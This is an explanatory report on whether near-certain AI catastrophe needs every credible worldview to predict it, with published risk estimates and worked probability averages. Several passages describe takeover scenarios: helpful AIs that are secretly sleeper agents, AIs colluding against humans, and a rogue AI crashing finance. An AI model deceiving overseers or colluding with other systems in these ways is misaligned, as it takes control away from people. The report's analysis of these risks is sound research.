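# Whether near-certain AI doom requires every credible worldview to predict catastrophe

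## The dispute and the terms it uses

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do any intellectual work a person can do, and then systems that do it better. Many people who study the consequences think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. They disagree about the probability of this, informally called "p(doom)", and published estimates range from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. For years, only a small community debated the question. The debate reached the general public in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then learned that leading researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction.

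Some people who take the danger of AI seriously think disaster is nearly certain. Others think it is far too likely but not nearly certain. They argue that nobody knows how AI development will go and that some of the worldviews that seem credible are hopeful, so anyone who gives the hopeful ones a fair share of belief must end up well short of certainty. Pessimists can reply that no hopeful worldview deserves a real share of belief, or that disaster remains likely even if one of them is right. The dispute is over whether a person can be nearly certain of disaster only if every credible worldview predicts it, and how much room the hopeful ones leave for disaster.

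### Terms

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI more capable than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Catastrophe, informally called "doom", means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI accident that killed a million people but left the rest of humanity in charge would not count. A dictatorship run by humans with the help of obedient AI would not count either, though several writers include that case in their own estimates.

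The probabilities in this dispute are subjective, meaning that each one measures how strongly a person believes something. They cannot be frequencies, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superhuman AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself offered 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports this remark alongside estimates as far apart as Elon Musk's 20 percent and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Hinton may well be right about where the numbers come from, but a person's guesses still have to be consistent with one another. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely cannot also think a dry day is 50 percent likely, and the argument from averaging needs only this sort of consistency.

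A worldview is an account of how AI development goes that is specific enough to give its own probability of catastrophe. One example, at least in outline, is that AI improves step by step over many years, and people correct each generation's faults before the next arrives. The weight of a worldview is the probability that it is right, and the risk within a worldview is the probability of catastrophe if it is right. These are easy to confuse in conversation. A person who calls a hopeful story "unlikely to save us" may mean that the story is probably false, or that it might be true and we would die anyway.

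On a pessimistic worldview, catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods. On a hopeful worldview, survival has a substantial chance, though catastrophe can still be more likely than not. In this report, near-certainty means an overall probability of catastrophe of at least 95 percent.

### The pessimists

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about what follows if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*). According to Gioino's summary in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), they reason that such a system would develop goals its makers never intended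 and would almost certainly end human life. In *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic reviewer restated the title with its conditions and added "probably" before "dies", the word that most of the present dispute is about.

As a group, MIRI's researchers hold much the same view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The researchers also write there that they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

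Both the book's claim and the numbers predate the book. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post presented as an April Fool's joke that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this episode. Yudkowsky also told a reporter that there was a 99.5 percent chance of AI killing him. The reporter recalled this exchange, from their first meeting, in a New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), so the figure predates September 2025, but it is unclear by how much.

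In 2022 Soares put his own estimate of the chance of doom from misaligned AI, excluding deliberate misuse, at over 90 percent within the lifetimes of people now alive. He listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, including good technical solutions and good coordination between the people and governments involved. He granted that these are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to manage one is more likely to manage the others, and that multiplying their separate chances would therefore make survival look too unlikely. He also left some probability for his whole model being wrong, and some for humanity avoiding the problem by another route, such as copying human minds into computers first. His estimate already includes those allowances. Because "over 90 percent" could still mean less than 95 percent, Soares may or may not have been nearly certain in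 2022 in the sense used here.

Soares's latest public estimate looks lower, but it covers only the next ten years. On a podcast in the autumn of 2026, he agreed that there was more than a 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and also said that he did not think the outcome inevitable. Gioino reports that Soares compared his confidence to a forecast about a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which he is sure who will win but unsure which piece will give checkmate. The chance that nobody builds superhuman AI within the decade lowers the ten-year figure. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 95 percent once superhuman AI exists, and gives a 55 percent chance that it arrives, with time to do its damage, inside ten years. That person's ten-year figure is about 52 percent (0.55 × 0.95), though their view of the danger from superhuman AI has not changed. Some estimates assume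 that someone builds superhuman AI and others do not, so two figures can be compared only if both rest on the same condition.

### The moderates

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the risk of extinction at about 33 percent in March 2023, though he said he went back and forth more than he could justify. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), he expected many generations of intermediate systems between the AI of that year and an AI able to kill everyone on its own. Some would be as capable as the greatest human scientists and at least partly cooperative. These systems might solve alignment, help defend against later AIs, or fail in ways that teach engineers how to fix problems or alarm governments into slowing development. A killer AI would have to prepare in secret, while the helpful ones could work in the open with all the computing power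 and data people could give them. Alexander thought the helpful systems would probably succeed before a killer AI was ready.

Alexander's pessimistic case, in the same essay, is the same story except that some or all of the helpful systems are sleeper agents, which behave well while they wait for a chance to act on other goals. Their solution to alignment would then be convincing but wrong. His 33 percent reflects his judgement of how likely that change is, along with several related questions about how AI will develop. It does not come from a formal average, and the essay contains none.

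By June 2026 his figure had fallen. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 20 percent chance that the first AI systems past the "point of no return" will want to eliminate humans. Past that point, humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to do so. He would say 50 percent if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary corporate incentives encourage, so by his estimates the effort companies are already making removes more than half of that risk.

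If the first such systems do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. That adds 24 points (30 percent of the remaining 80) to his 20 percent, for a total of 44 percent. Only part of the addition is catastrophe in the sense defined above. A partly misaligned AI that keeps people alive but takes over their future would count. An AI that faithfully serves an abhorrent human regime would not, nor would a nuclear war on the way to superhuman AI, unless AI caused it. By this definition, then, his 2026 figure is between 20 and 44 percent. His 2023 figure of 33 percent concerned extinction, so the fair comparison is with the 20 percent.

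The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful still. Alexander's 2023 essay lists him at 3 percent. In September 2025, MacAskill commented on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)" and gave his own range as 1 to 10 percent, depending on what exactly one counts. The wider range is sometimes quoted as his estimate, but it is better read as covering his views and those of several other researchers who share his general outlook, most of whom he thinks are more worried than he is.

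In practice, MacAskill differs from the pessimists mostly on strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt. MacAskill wants "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI development at the critical moment. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work will prove insufficient, and another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that it will suffice. Both questions are fair, but someone who puts the risk at 30 percent has not claimed to be confident of either outcome. Bensinger said in the same discussion that agreement on slowing down and on government involvement mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or something worse. Nobody in this exchange thinks the risk is small enough to ignore, and a successful argument against near-certainty would not show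 that it is.

### Averaging over worldviews

To average over worldviews, a person lists them so that exactly one is right and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. They multiply each weight by the probability of catastrophe if that worldview is right, then add the products to get the overall probability of catastrophe. By probability theory, anyone who accepts the list and the numbers must accept the result, so any disagreement can only be about the list or the numbers.

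In his comment, MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will see three to five years of progress in one. But he gives a 10 to 20 percent probability to a much larger "software explosion", in which AI systems improve their own successors so fast that ten or more years of progress, or something far beyond that, arrives in one. He does not say how dangerous that case would be, but his other estimates put an upper limit on the danger. If the large explosion has a probability of 20 percent and his overall risk is at most 10 percent, the risk within it could reach 50 percent only if every other case is perfectly safe. If its probability is 10 percent, it could mean certain doom, but again only if every other case is perfectly safe. Since he does see risk in other cases, he must think that humanity has a real chance even if progress is very fast, or else his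 overall figure should be near the top of his range or above it.

Alexander comes closest to writing out an average, using only two cases, one in which the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development and one in which they do not. Before he thought a pause was realistic, he put the chance of doom at 20 percent. In 2026 he gave a pause a 40 percent chance and noted in *My AI Opinions* that this should lower his estimate, perhaps to 12 percent. That figure combines a 60 percent chance of no pause, where the risk stays at 20 percent, with a 40 percent chance of a pause, where the risk is counted as zero.

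He then declined to make the change, mainly for two reasons. First, a pause is more likely in worlds that were already going well, where progress is slower and more visible accidents alarm people. Worlds without a pause are therefore worse than average, and the risk in them should be above 20 percent. Second, a pause mostly postpones the danger, so some risk remains even with one. He thought his true figure was a few points above 20 without a pause, and a few points below 20 after allowing for the chance of one. If those figures are 23 and 18, the implied risk with a pause is about 10 percent. He rounded both back to 20 and admitted that he might simply be attached to the number.

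His small example already shows the main hazard. The one-line multiplication gave 12, but considering what else would be true in a world that paused moved the answer back towards 20. A person who had copied an old estimate into the "no pause" slot would have missed this correction.

Pessimists can make the same point against hopeful worldviews. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a partial defence of confident predictions of doom, contrasts modern aviation with new computer programs. A plane crash usually takes several independent failures, while a new program usually fails the first time someone runs it. If superhuman AI is like a new program, the risk can be high in nearly every case on the list even when the details are very uncertain. If it is like aviation, the hopeful cases are safer and probably also deserve more weight.

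Anyone forming a weighted average of different worldviews' probabilities of doom, or checking someone else's, can start by calculating how much weight a hopeful worldview needs before near-certainty becomes impossible. The next step is to list the worldviews without counting the same hope twice, and to decide how evidence should change their weights. Then each hopeful worldview should be judged on its own evidence. One holds that AI will improve gradually enough for people to respond, another that alignment is easier than the pessimists fear, and a third that a visible but survivable failure will provoke a useful reaction. Some of the probability of survival may lie in possibilities nobody has listed, which raises the question of whether a hopeful person has to say how humanity survives. The next questions are whether to use a weighted average or another rule to combine the probabilities,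 and how far to defer to researchers who disagree. Each side's suspicions that the other is biased are best left until last, when it is clear which numbers they would change.

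## How much weight on one hopeful worldview ends near-certainty

A person can be nearly certain of catastrophe and still give a hopeful worldview some chance of being right. Simple algebra gives the limit on that chance, which depends on how much the worldview adds to the overall probability of survival.

### The limit

Write w for a worldview's weight, r for the risk within it and P for the overall probability of catastrophe. The average described earlier, an application of the law of total probability, is then:

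P = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The chance of avoiding catastrophe within a worldview is 1 − r, so the overall chance of survival is:

1 − P = w₁(1 − r₁) + w₂(1 − r₂) + … + wₙ(1 − rₙ)

P reaches a threshold T only if this second sum is no more than 1 − T. If T is 95 percent, all the worldviews together, including the pessimistic one, can add at most 5 percentage points to the probability of survival. A worldview with a weight of 10 percent and a risk of 90 percent adds one point, as does a worldview with a weight of 2 percent and a risk of 50 percent.

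Near-certainty therefore does not require every credible worldview to predict catastrophe. It does require the hopeful ones to contribute very little survival in total.

The limit is easiest to see with just two worldviews. Let the pessimistic one have risk d, and let the hopeful one have weight w and a lower risk b. Then:

P = (1 − w)d + wb = d − w(d − b)

Requiring P to be at least T and solving for w gives:

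w ≤ (d − T) / (d − b)

The numerator is the pessimistic worldview's risk minus the threshold, and the denominator is the pessimistic worldview's risk minus the hopeful worldview's risk. If the pessimistic worldview's risk is exactly 95 percent and the threshold is also 95 percent, the numerator is zero, so any weight on the hopeful worldview brings the overall risk below the threshold.

The table gives the largest weight a hopeful worldview can have before the overall probability drops below the threshold.

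| Risk within the pessimistic worldview | Threshold | Limit if the hopeful risk is 20% | Limit if it is 50% | Limit if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 11.4% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 97% | 95% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 95% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

Someone whose pessimistic worldview has a 99 percent risk of doom can stay at least 95 percent confident of doom while giving up to a fifth of their belief to a worldview on which humanity has a one in five chance of surviving. They can give only about a twentieth to one on which humanity will probably be fine. At a 99 percent threshold, the limits are several times tighter, even though the pessimistic worldview in that row is more extreme.

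The highest public estimates of doom leave almost no weight for a hopeful worldview. If the pessimistic worldview gives no chance of survival, Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent allows a weight of about 0.6 percent on a worldview whose risk is 20 percent, and Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent allows a weight of 1 in 8,000.

The same constraint applies to extreme optimism. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington et al., 2026) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun as putting the chance of extinction below 0.01 percent. Anyone who agrees with him must give a weight below 1 in 2,000 to a worldview on which the chance is 20 percent, even if the chance is zero on every other worldview.

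### A worked example

The next table includes three hopeful worldviews: AI improves gradually enough for people to respond (gradual takeoff), alignment is easier than pessimists fear (easier alignment), and a survivable AI failure provokes a serious response (useful warning shots). The numbers are made up for illustration. For now, we assume that exactly one of the four rows is right.

| Worldview | Weight | Risk within it | Points of catastrophe | Points of survival |
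|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 85% | 99% | 84.15 | 0.85 |
| Gradual takeoff | 5% | 60% | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Easier alignment | 5% | 15% | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| Useful warning shots | 5% | 40% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 89.90 | 10.10 |

The risk assigned to gradual takeoff is high because time to respond does not guarantee a good response. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander thought a lot depended on how intelligent AI systems are when they begin to pursue a single goal relentlessly. He expected humanity to die if that happens at around the level of a very clever human, but to muddle through if it happens only far above that level. Both cases are possible in a gradual takeoff.

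The person in the example is a pessimist by ordinary standards. They think the pessimistic worldview is more than five times as likely as all the hopeful ones together, and they give no hopeful worldview more than a 5 percent chance of being right. Yet their overall probability of catastrophe is only 89.9 percent. That leaves a 10.1 percent chance of survival, about twice the maximum for near-certainty.

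Carlsmith and Soares seem to have disagreed in this way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies them to get about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised this to over 10 percent in May 2022. Soares argued that the original figure was much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In replies included there, Carlsmith's main guess was that they differed because he put more weight on fairly optimistic answers to many questions, such as how easy alignment is, how suddenly AI improves and how competently society reacts. The total could come out very differently even if no single optimistic answer was likely.

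The three hopeful worldviews do not lower the average equally. If the person in the example moved the weight on gradual takeoff and useful warning shots to the pessimistic worldview, the average would be 94.8 percent, so 5 percent on easier alignment is just enough on its own to rule out near-certainty. If gradual takeoff were the only hopeful worldview, the average would be about 97 percent, and with only useful warning shots it would be about 96 percent. A pessimist can therefore give 5 percent to either one alone and remain nearly certain.

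Herrington and colleagues built an online tool for this kind of arithmetic. Users split the future into sets of worlds, enter their own probabilities, and see how much changing each one would move the total. In the example here, moving one point of weight away from the pessimistic worldview lowers the average by 0.84 points if it goes to easier alignment and by 0.39 if it goes to gradual takeoff. Raising the risk within gradual takeoff from 60 to 70 percent adds half a point to the average.

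The average depends most on the risk within the pessimistic worldview, which people arguing about hopeful worldviews can easily overlook. That worldview has 85 percent of the weight, so if its risk were 95 percent instead of 99, the average would fall by 3.4 points. A small doubt about whether it implies doom can therefore move the average as much as a large change in one of the hopeful rows.

### Two ways to defend near-certainty

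To raise the probability of catastrophe from 89.9 to 95 percent, the pessimist has to argue for lower weights on the three hopeful worldviews or higher risks within them. If the risks stay the same, the total weight of these worldviews has to fall from 15 percent to 6.6 percent, or 2.2 percent each. Keeping the current weights would require an average risk of 72 percent within these worldviews, up from 38 percent.

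A pessimist who uses both arguments can rely less on each. Cutting the weight on every hopeful worldview by a third, and the chance of survival under each by a third, raises the average probability of doom to almost exactly 95 percent.

Soares gives reasons both to put less weight on a hopeful worldview and to expect more risk within it. He thinks easy alignment is improbable, and compares hoping for it to a programmer thinking "maybe my code won't have bugs". But he also argues that alignment need not be extraordinarily hard for everyone to die. It only has to be too hard to finish in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable AI and somebody deploying a dangerous one. This second argument could be right even if alignment is easier than most pessimists fear, so it raises the risk within a hopeful worldview.

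Soares expects few warning shots, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it does get. Carlsmith replied with a case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before an extreme effort brings it under control. He could imagine this leading to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change enough minds, but he didn't expect one to happen.

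That is a fair answer, but for this case it leaves Soares only the first defence. If such a disaster would bring the risk down to 40 percent, as in the example, and no other hopeful worldview has any weight, then under the formula near-certainty requires this one to have a weight of at most 6.8 percent. Soares may well think such a disaster is far less likely than that, but the case for near-certainty depends on his being right.

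To defend near-certainty, a pessimist has to either justify a low weight on the hopeful worldview by showing that it is probably false, or justify a high risk within it by explaining how catastrophe would happen even if it were true.

It is also easy to count the same doubt twice, once in a worldview's weight and once in the risk within it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a warning shot and a 25 percent chance that people use it well. A "useful warning shots" worldview then has a weight of 5 percent, which already accounts for the chance that people waste the warning. A broader "warning shots" worldview has a weight of 20 percent, and the chance of waste is counted in the risk instead. If that risk is 40 percent after a useful warning and 99 percent after a wasted one, the risk within the broader worldview is about 84 percent. Either method gives the same overall answer, but someone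 who combines the 5 percent weight with the 84 percent risk has counted the chance of waste twice.

Soares's estimates show how hard it is to reach near-certainty, even without listing hopeful worldviews. Using a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, he gave 85 percent to sufficiently powerful AI being feasible by 2070, 95 percent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy, and 95 percent to the misaligned ones then causing catastrophe. The product is 77 percent, or 90 percent without the first premise, which is only about timing. For two steps to reach 95 percent together, their probabilities must average about 97.5 percent.

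Soares thought his result was too low because he had left out some routes to catastrophe and suspected that he had not fully escaped what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People who break a claim into many steps tend to doubt each one modestly, and multiplying the probabilities makes the whole claim look unlikely. Six steps at 50 percent each give less than 2 percent, even if the case for the whole claim is strong.

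The same habit can inflate hope. Someone who gives 5 percent to every hopeful worldview they hear about, just to be polite, will have assigned half their belief to such worldviews after ten of them, without checking whether any is plausible or whether several are the same idea. The 15 percent in the example is only as well supported as each 5 percent in it.

### Confidence in the argument itself

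The risk of 99 percent within the pessimistic worldview usually comes from an argument, and it is only as reliable as the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this for scientific risk assessments. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

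A risk report gives only the first term on the right, the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning holds. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

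Ord and colleagues focus on very low probabilities, with particle accelerators as their main case, but they note that the same reasoning applies to extremely high ones, which doubt about the argument lowers. For example, an argument might make doom 99 percent likely if it is sound. If there is a 10 percent chance that it is unsound, and a 50 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability of doom is 94.1 percent. The chance of survival rises almost sixfold, from 1 percent to 5.9 percent.

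This is the same two-worldview average as before, with "the argument is unsound" as the hopeful worldview, so the first table also shows how reliable an argument has to be. An argument for a 99 percent risk supports near-certainty only if it is at least 92 percent likely to be sound, assuming the risk would be 50 percent if it were unsound.

It is unclear whether 92 percent is a lot to ask. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. An informal argument about a technology nobody has built yet is presumably less reliable than a typical biomedical paper, though nobody can say by how much.

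"Probing the Improbable" separates three places where an argument can go wrong: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because the physics of his time did not include radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

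The theory behind the case for AI doom is roughly that capable systems with goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. The model is that the AI systems that companies actually train will be like this, and will have goals their makers did not intend. Someone who is 95 percent sure of the theory, and 95 percent sure of the model if the theory is right, is only about 90 percent sure of the argument, even if the arithmetic is perfect.

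Alexander made a similar distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagined an election forecast that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. His own confidence that the incumbent will win would be much lower than the confidence inside the forecast, because programmers write disastrous bugs, and website staff publish the wrong candidate's number, far more often than one time in a billion.

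One objection is that a mistake could just as well have made the forecast too low. Alexander answered that, before seeing the forecast, a person would have put the incumbent's chances at about 50 percent, and only strong evidence should move that estimate far. A flaw in the forecast weakens the evidence, so the estimate should move back towards 50 percent.

He allowed an exception for cases like a lottery with a billion players. If Bob has one ticket, he is no more likely to win because someone has misunderstood how the lottery works. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no reason to think anyone rigged it for Bob. So a possible flaw in an argument matters only if the person would have believed something less extreme without the argument. In the doom example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw. If the risk without the argument is 90 percent, the total is 98.1 percent. If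 that risk is 10 percent, the total is 90.1 percent. Moderates and pessimists disagree about which starting point is closer to the truth.

Pessimists can also strengthen their case with a second, independent argument. Ord and colleagues point out that it would cover some of the cases in which the first one fails. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 1 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent when both fail, the total risk is 98.5 percent. But if both arguments depend on the same assumption about how training shapes an AI's goals, a single mistake can defeat both, and the chance that both are unsound stays close to 10 percent.

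A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still tiny. Similarly, the standard argument for doom could contain a mistake, and doom could still be likely for other reasons.

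Someone who has already averaged over worldviews should be careful not to subtract twice for the same possible mistake. Carlsmith suggested to Soares that one could skip most of the premises, note that people at MIRI think doom is very likely if human-level AI arrives by 2070, and ask: "What's your probability that they're right?" Suppose someone answers 85 percent, takes MIRI's figure to be 99 percent, and puts the risk at 38 percent if MIRI is wrong. The result is 89.9 percent, the same as in the worked example, because the three hopeful rows there are three ways for MIRI to be wrong. Lowering the 99 percent as well, because alignment might be easier than MIRI thinks, would count that possibility twice. Soares's 2022 estimate of "over 90 percent" already includes a deduction of this kind, as well as the minimum chance of survival that other escape routes provide. Anyone who wants to lower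 it further needs to identify a doubt that Soares left out or gave too little weight.

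## Dividing the future into worldviews without counting twice

The averaging formula requires a list of worldviews of which exactly one is right, but the hopes people voice rarely form such a list. Takeoff could be gradual, alignment could be easy, and an accident could alarm governments, all in the same future. Someone who gives each of these its own share of the total probability may count the same chance of survival two or three times.

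### From questions to separate cases

Starting with questions is easier than starting with worldviews. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander lists six questions that separate his hopeful story from the version in which the helpful AI systems are sleeper agents.

Alexander asks how coherent AI systems will be before any of them can kill everyone. A coherent system pursues one goal rather than acting on a jumble of habits. Coherence seems to grow with intelligence, since ants run on reflexes while humans sometimes plan. But he expects it to grow gradually, and by 2023 language models had become surprisingly capable with very little coherence.

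He also asks whether AI systems would side with one another or with humans. In his example, a cake-making AI that secretly wants sugar crystals could plot with a steak-making AI that wants protein crystals, or it could show humans what went wrong with its motives in exchange for money to spend on sugar. Millions of systems planning a revolt would have to discuss it at length, and people might notice. Yudkowsky worries that superintelligent systems could make binding commitments to one another without any discussion that people could intercept. Alexander thinks systems that can do good alignment research will arrive before systems that can make such commitments.

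Another question is whether people can check an alignment solution they could not have found themselves. It took Newton to invent calculus, but anyone who uses it can confirm that it works. But many students can follow Newton's theory of gravity, and it took Einstein to notice that it was subtly wrong.

The ease of building superweapons matters because an AI that kills everyone too early also shuts down the power plants it runs on. To survive without people, it needs either an economy that robots can already run or something like self-replicating nanotechnology. If a system only slightly smarter than the best human scientists could build such nanotechnology, there would be very little time between AI that can help with alignment and AI that can kill everyone. If nobody can build it, the main danger is a revolt by AI systems after people have handed them much of the economy.

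Alexander's last two questions are whether AI will jump directly from below human level to far above it, and how people will respond to deceptive AI. The jump could happen if one training run in a thousand stumbles on something the other 999 missed. When people catch a few sleeper agents, they might suspect every similar system, or they might treat the case as one faulty product. Alexander is not very optimistic about their response, though he was encouraged by how alarmed people were at the fairly mild misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

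Six questions with two answers each produce 64 combinations, which are too many to judge usefully one by one. But many of the combinations barely differ in risk. If AI jumps suddenly to a lethal level, people would have no time to catch sleeper agents, so it hardly matters how they would have treated them. Some answers also tend to go together, since the same jump could raise both intelligence and coherence.

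The three hopeful worldviews from the earlier example overlap for a similar reason. In Alexander's story, the same intermediate systems do the alignment research, give engineers failures to learn from, and frighten governments. A useful warning shot requires an AI that can cause a disaster but is too weak to cause an existential catastrophe, and such systems are much more likely to exist if takeoff is gradual. Gradual takeoff is therefore partly a precondition for the other hopes, and it is a mistake to treat it as their rival.

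The overlap disappears if a person asks the questions in a fixed order and puts each future into the first case that fits. Suppose someone gives easy alignment a 10 percent chance, whatever the speed of takeoff, and gradual takeoff a 40 percent chance. If alignment is hard and takeoff is gradual, they give a useful warning shot a 25 percent chance. They put the risk across all gradual futures at 60 percent and keep the other risks from the earlier example.

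| Case | Weight | Risk within it | Points of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment, at any speed | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Hard alignment, gradual takeoff, useful warning shot | 9% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Hard alignment, gradual takeoff, no useful warning shot | 27% | 73% | 19.8 |
| Hard alignment, sudden takeoff | 54% | 99% | 53.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 78.4 |

If the same person had simply listed gradual takeoff at 40 percent, easy alignment at 10 and useful warning shots at 9, they would have had only 41 percent left for the pessimistic worldview. Their average would have been 69.7 percent. The difference of almost nine points comes entirely from counting some futures twice.

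The figure in the third row has to rise from 60 to 73 percent, which is easy to miss. The original 60 percent covered every gradual takeoff, including those where alignment is easy or a warning shot helps. Those futures are now in other rows, and the gradual takeoffs that remain are worse than average. Someone who corrected the weights but kept the 60 percent would get 74.8 percent overall, which is still too low given their own beliefs.

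### How the length of the list affects the answer

Even a list without overlaps can distort the average. Suppose a person gives equal weight to a pessimistic worldview with a risk of 99 percent and a hopeful one with a risk of 40 percent, because they have no idea which is right. The average is 69.5 percent. If they split the hopeful worldview into three versions and weight all four worldviews equally, the average falls to about 55 percent. If they split the pessimistic worldview into three instead, the average rises to about 84 percent, although in neither case have they learned anything about AI.

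The length of the list influences the weights people assign, even though few people would make them exactly equal. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies in which people assigned probabilities to listed events. The answers leaned towards equal shares for whatever events the researchers had listed. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

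The effect may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 participants to repeat four experiments from 2003. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting the job. The original median answer was 40 percent when the wording suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23 percent when it suggested a field of applicants. Ding and Feldman found the effect again in this experiment and most of the others, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in an experiment where people chose between bets.

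*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a mixture of the person's real support for an event and an equal share for each option listed. Suppose a person's evidence supports 85 percent for the pessimistic worldview, but equal shares make up a fifth of their judgement. They will give hopeful worldviews 22 percent in total if the list has one pessimistic row and one hopeful row, and 27 percent if it has one pessimistic row and three hopeful ones. That five-point difference is large when the limit for near-certainty may be only a few points.

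Soares's own estimates differed by more than that. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he reached 77 percent with three premises. He then assigned off-the-cuff numbers to Carlsmith's six premises and got 69 percent for what was meant to be the same claim.

A person can check for this by assigning the weights twice, first with all the hopeful worldviews merged into a single row, then with those kept separate and the pessimistic worldview split as well, perhaps into sudden takeoff, undetected deception and a race between countries. If the total weight on the hopeful worldviews changes much, it depends partly on how the list was divided.

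### Multiplying stages

Many people divide the future into stages instead of worldviews, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used the same method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, set out and criticised the calculation in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

Bentham's Bulldog named five things that could prevent catastrophe and estimated how likely each is to work if the ones before it fail. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. These estimates also divide the future into cases that don't overlap, because either one of the five is the first to work or none of them works.

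| What prevents catastrophe | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superhuman AI agents | 10% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 63.0% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 18.9% |
| People catch AI misbehaving and shut it down | 60% | 4.9% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
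| Nothing | | 2.6% |

The last line covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog assigns another 8 percent chance to people using AI to do something terrible, and some of those outcomes would also count as catastrophe here.

He pointed out that someone who expects each of five stages to go wrong with 90 percent probability should put the chance of catastrophe at only 59 percent. At 80 percent per stage, the chance is about one in three. To be 95 percent sure of catastrophe, a person has to be about 99 percent sure that each stage will go wrong, given that the earlier ones did.

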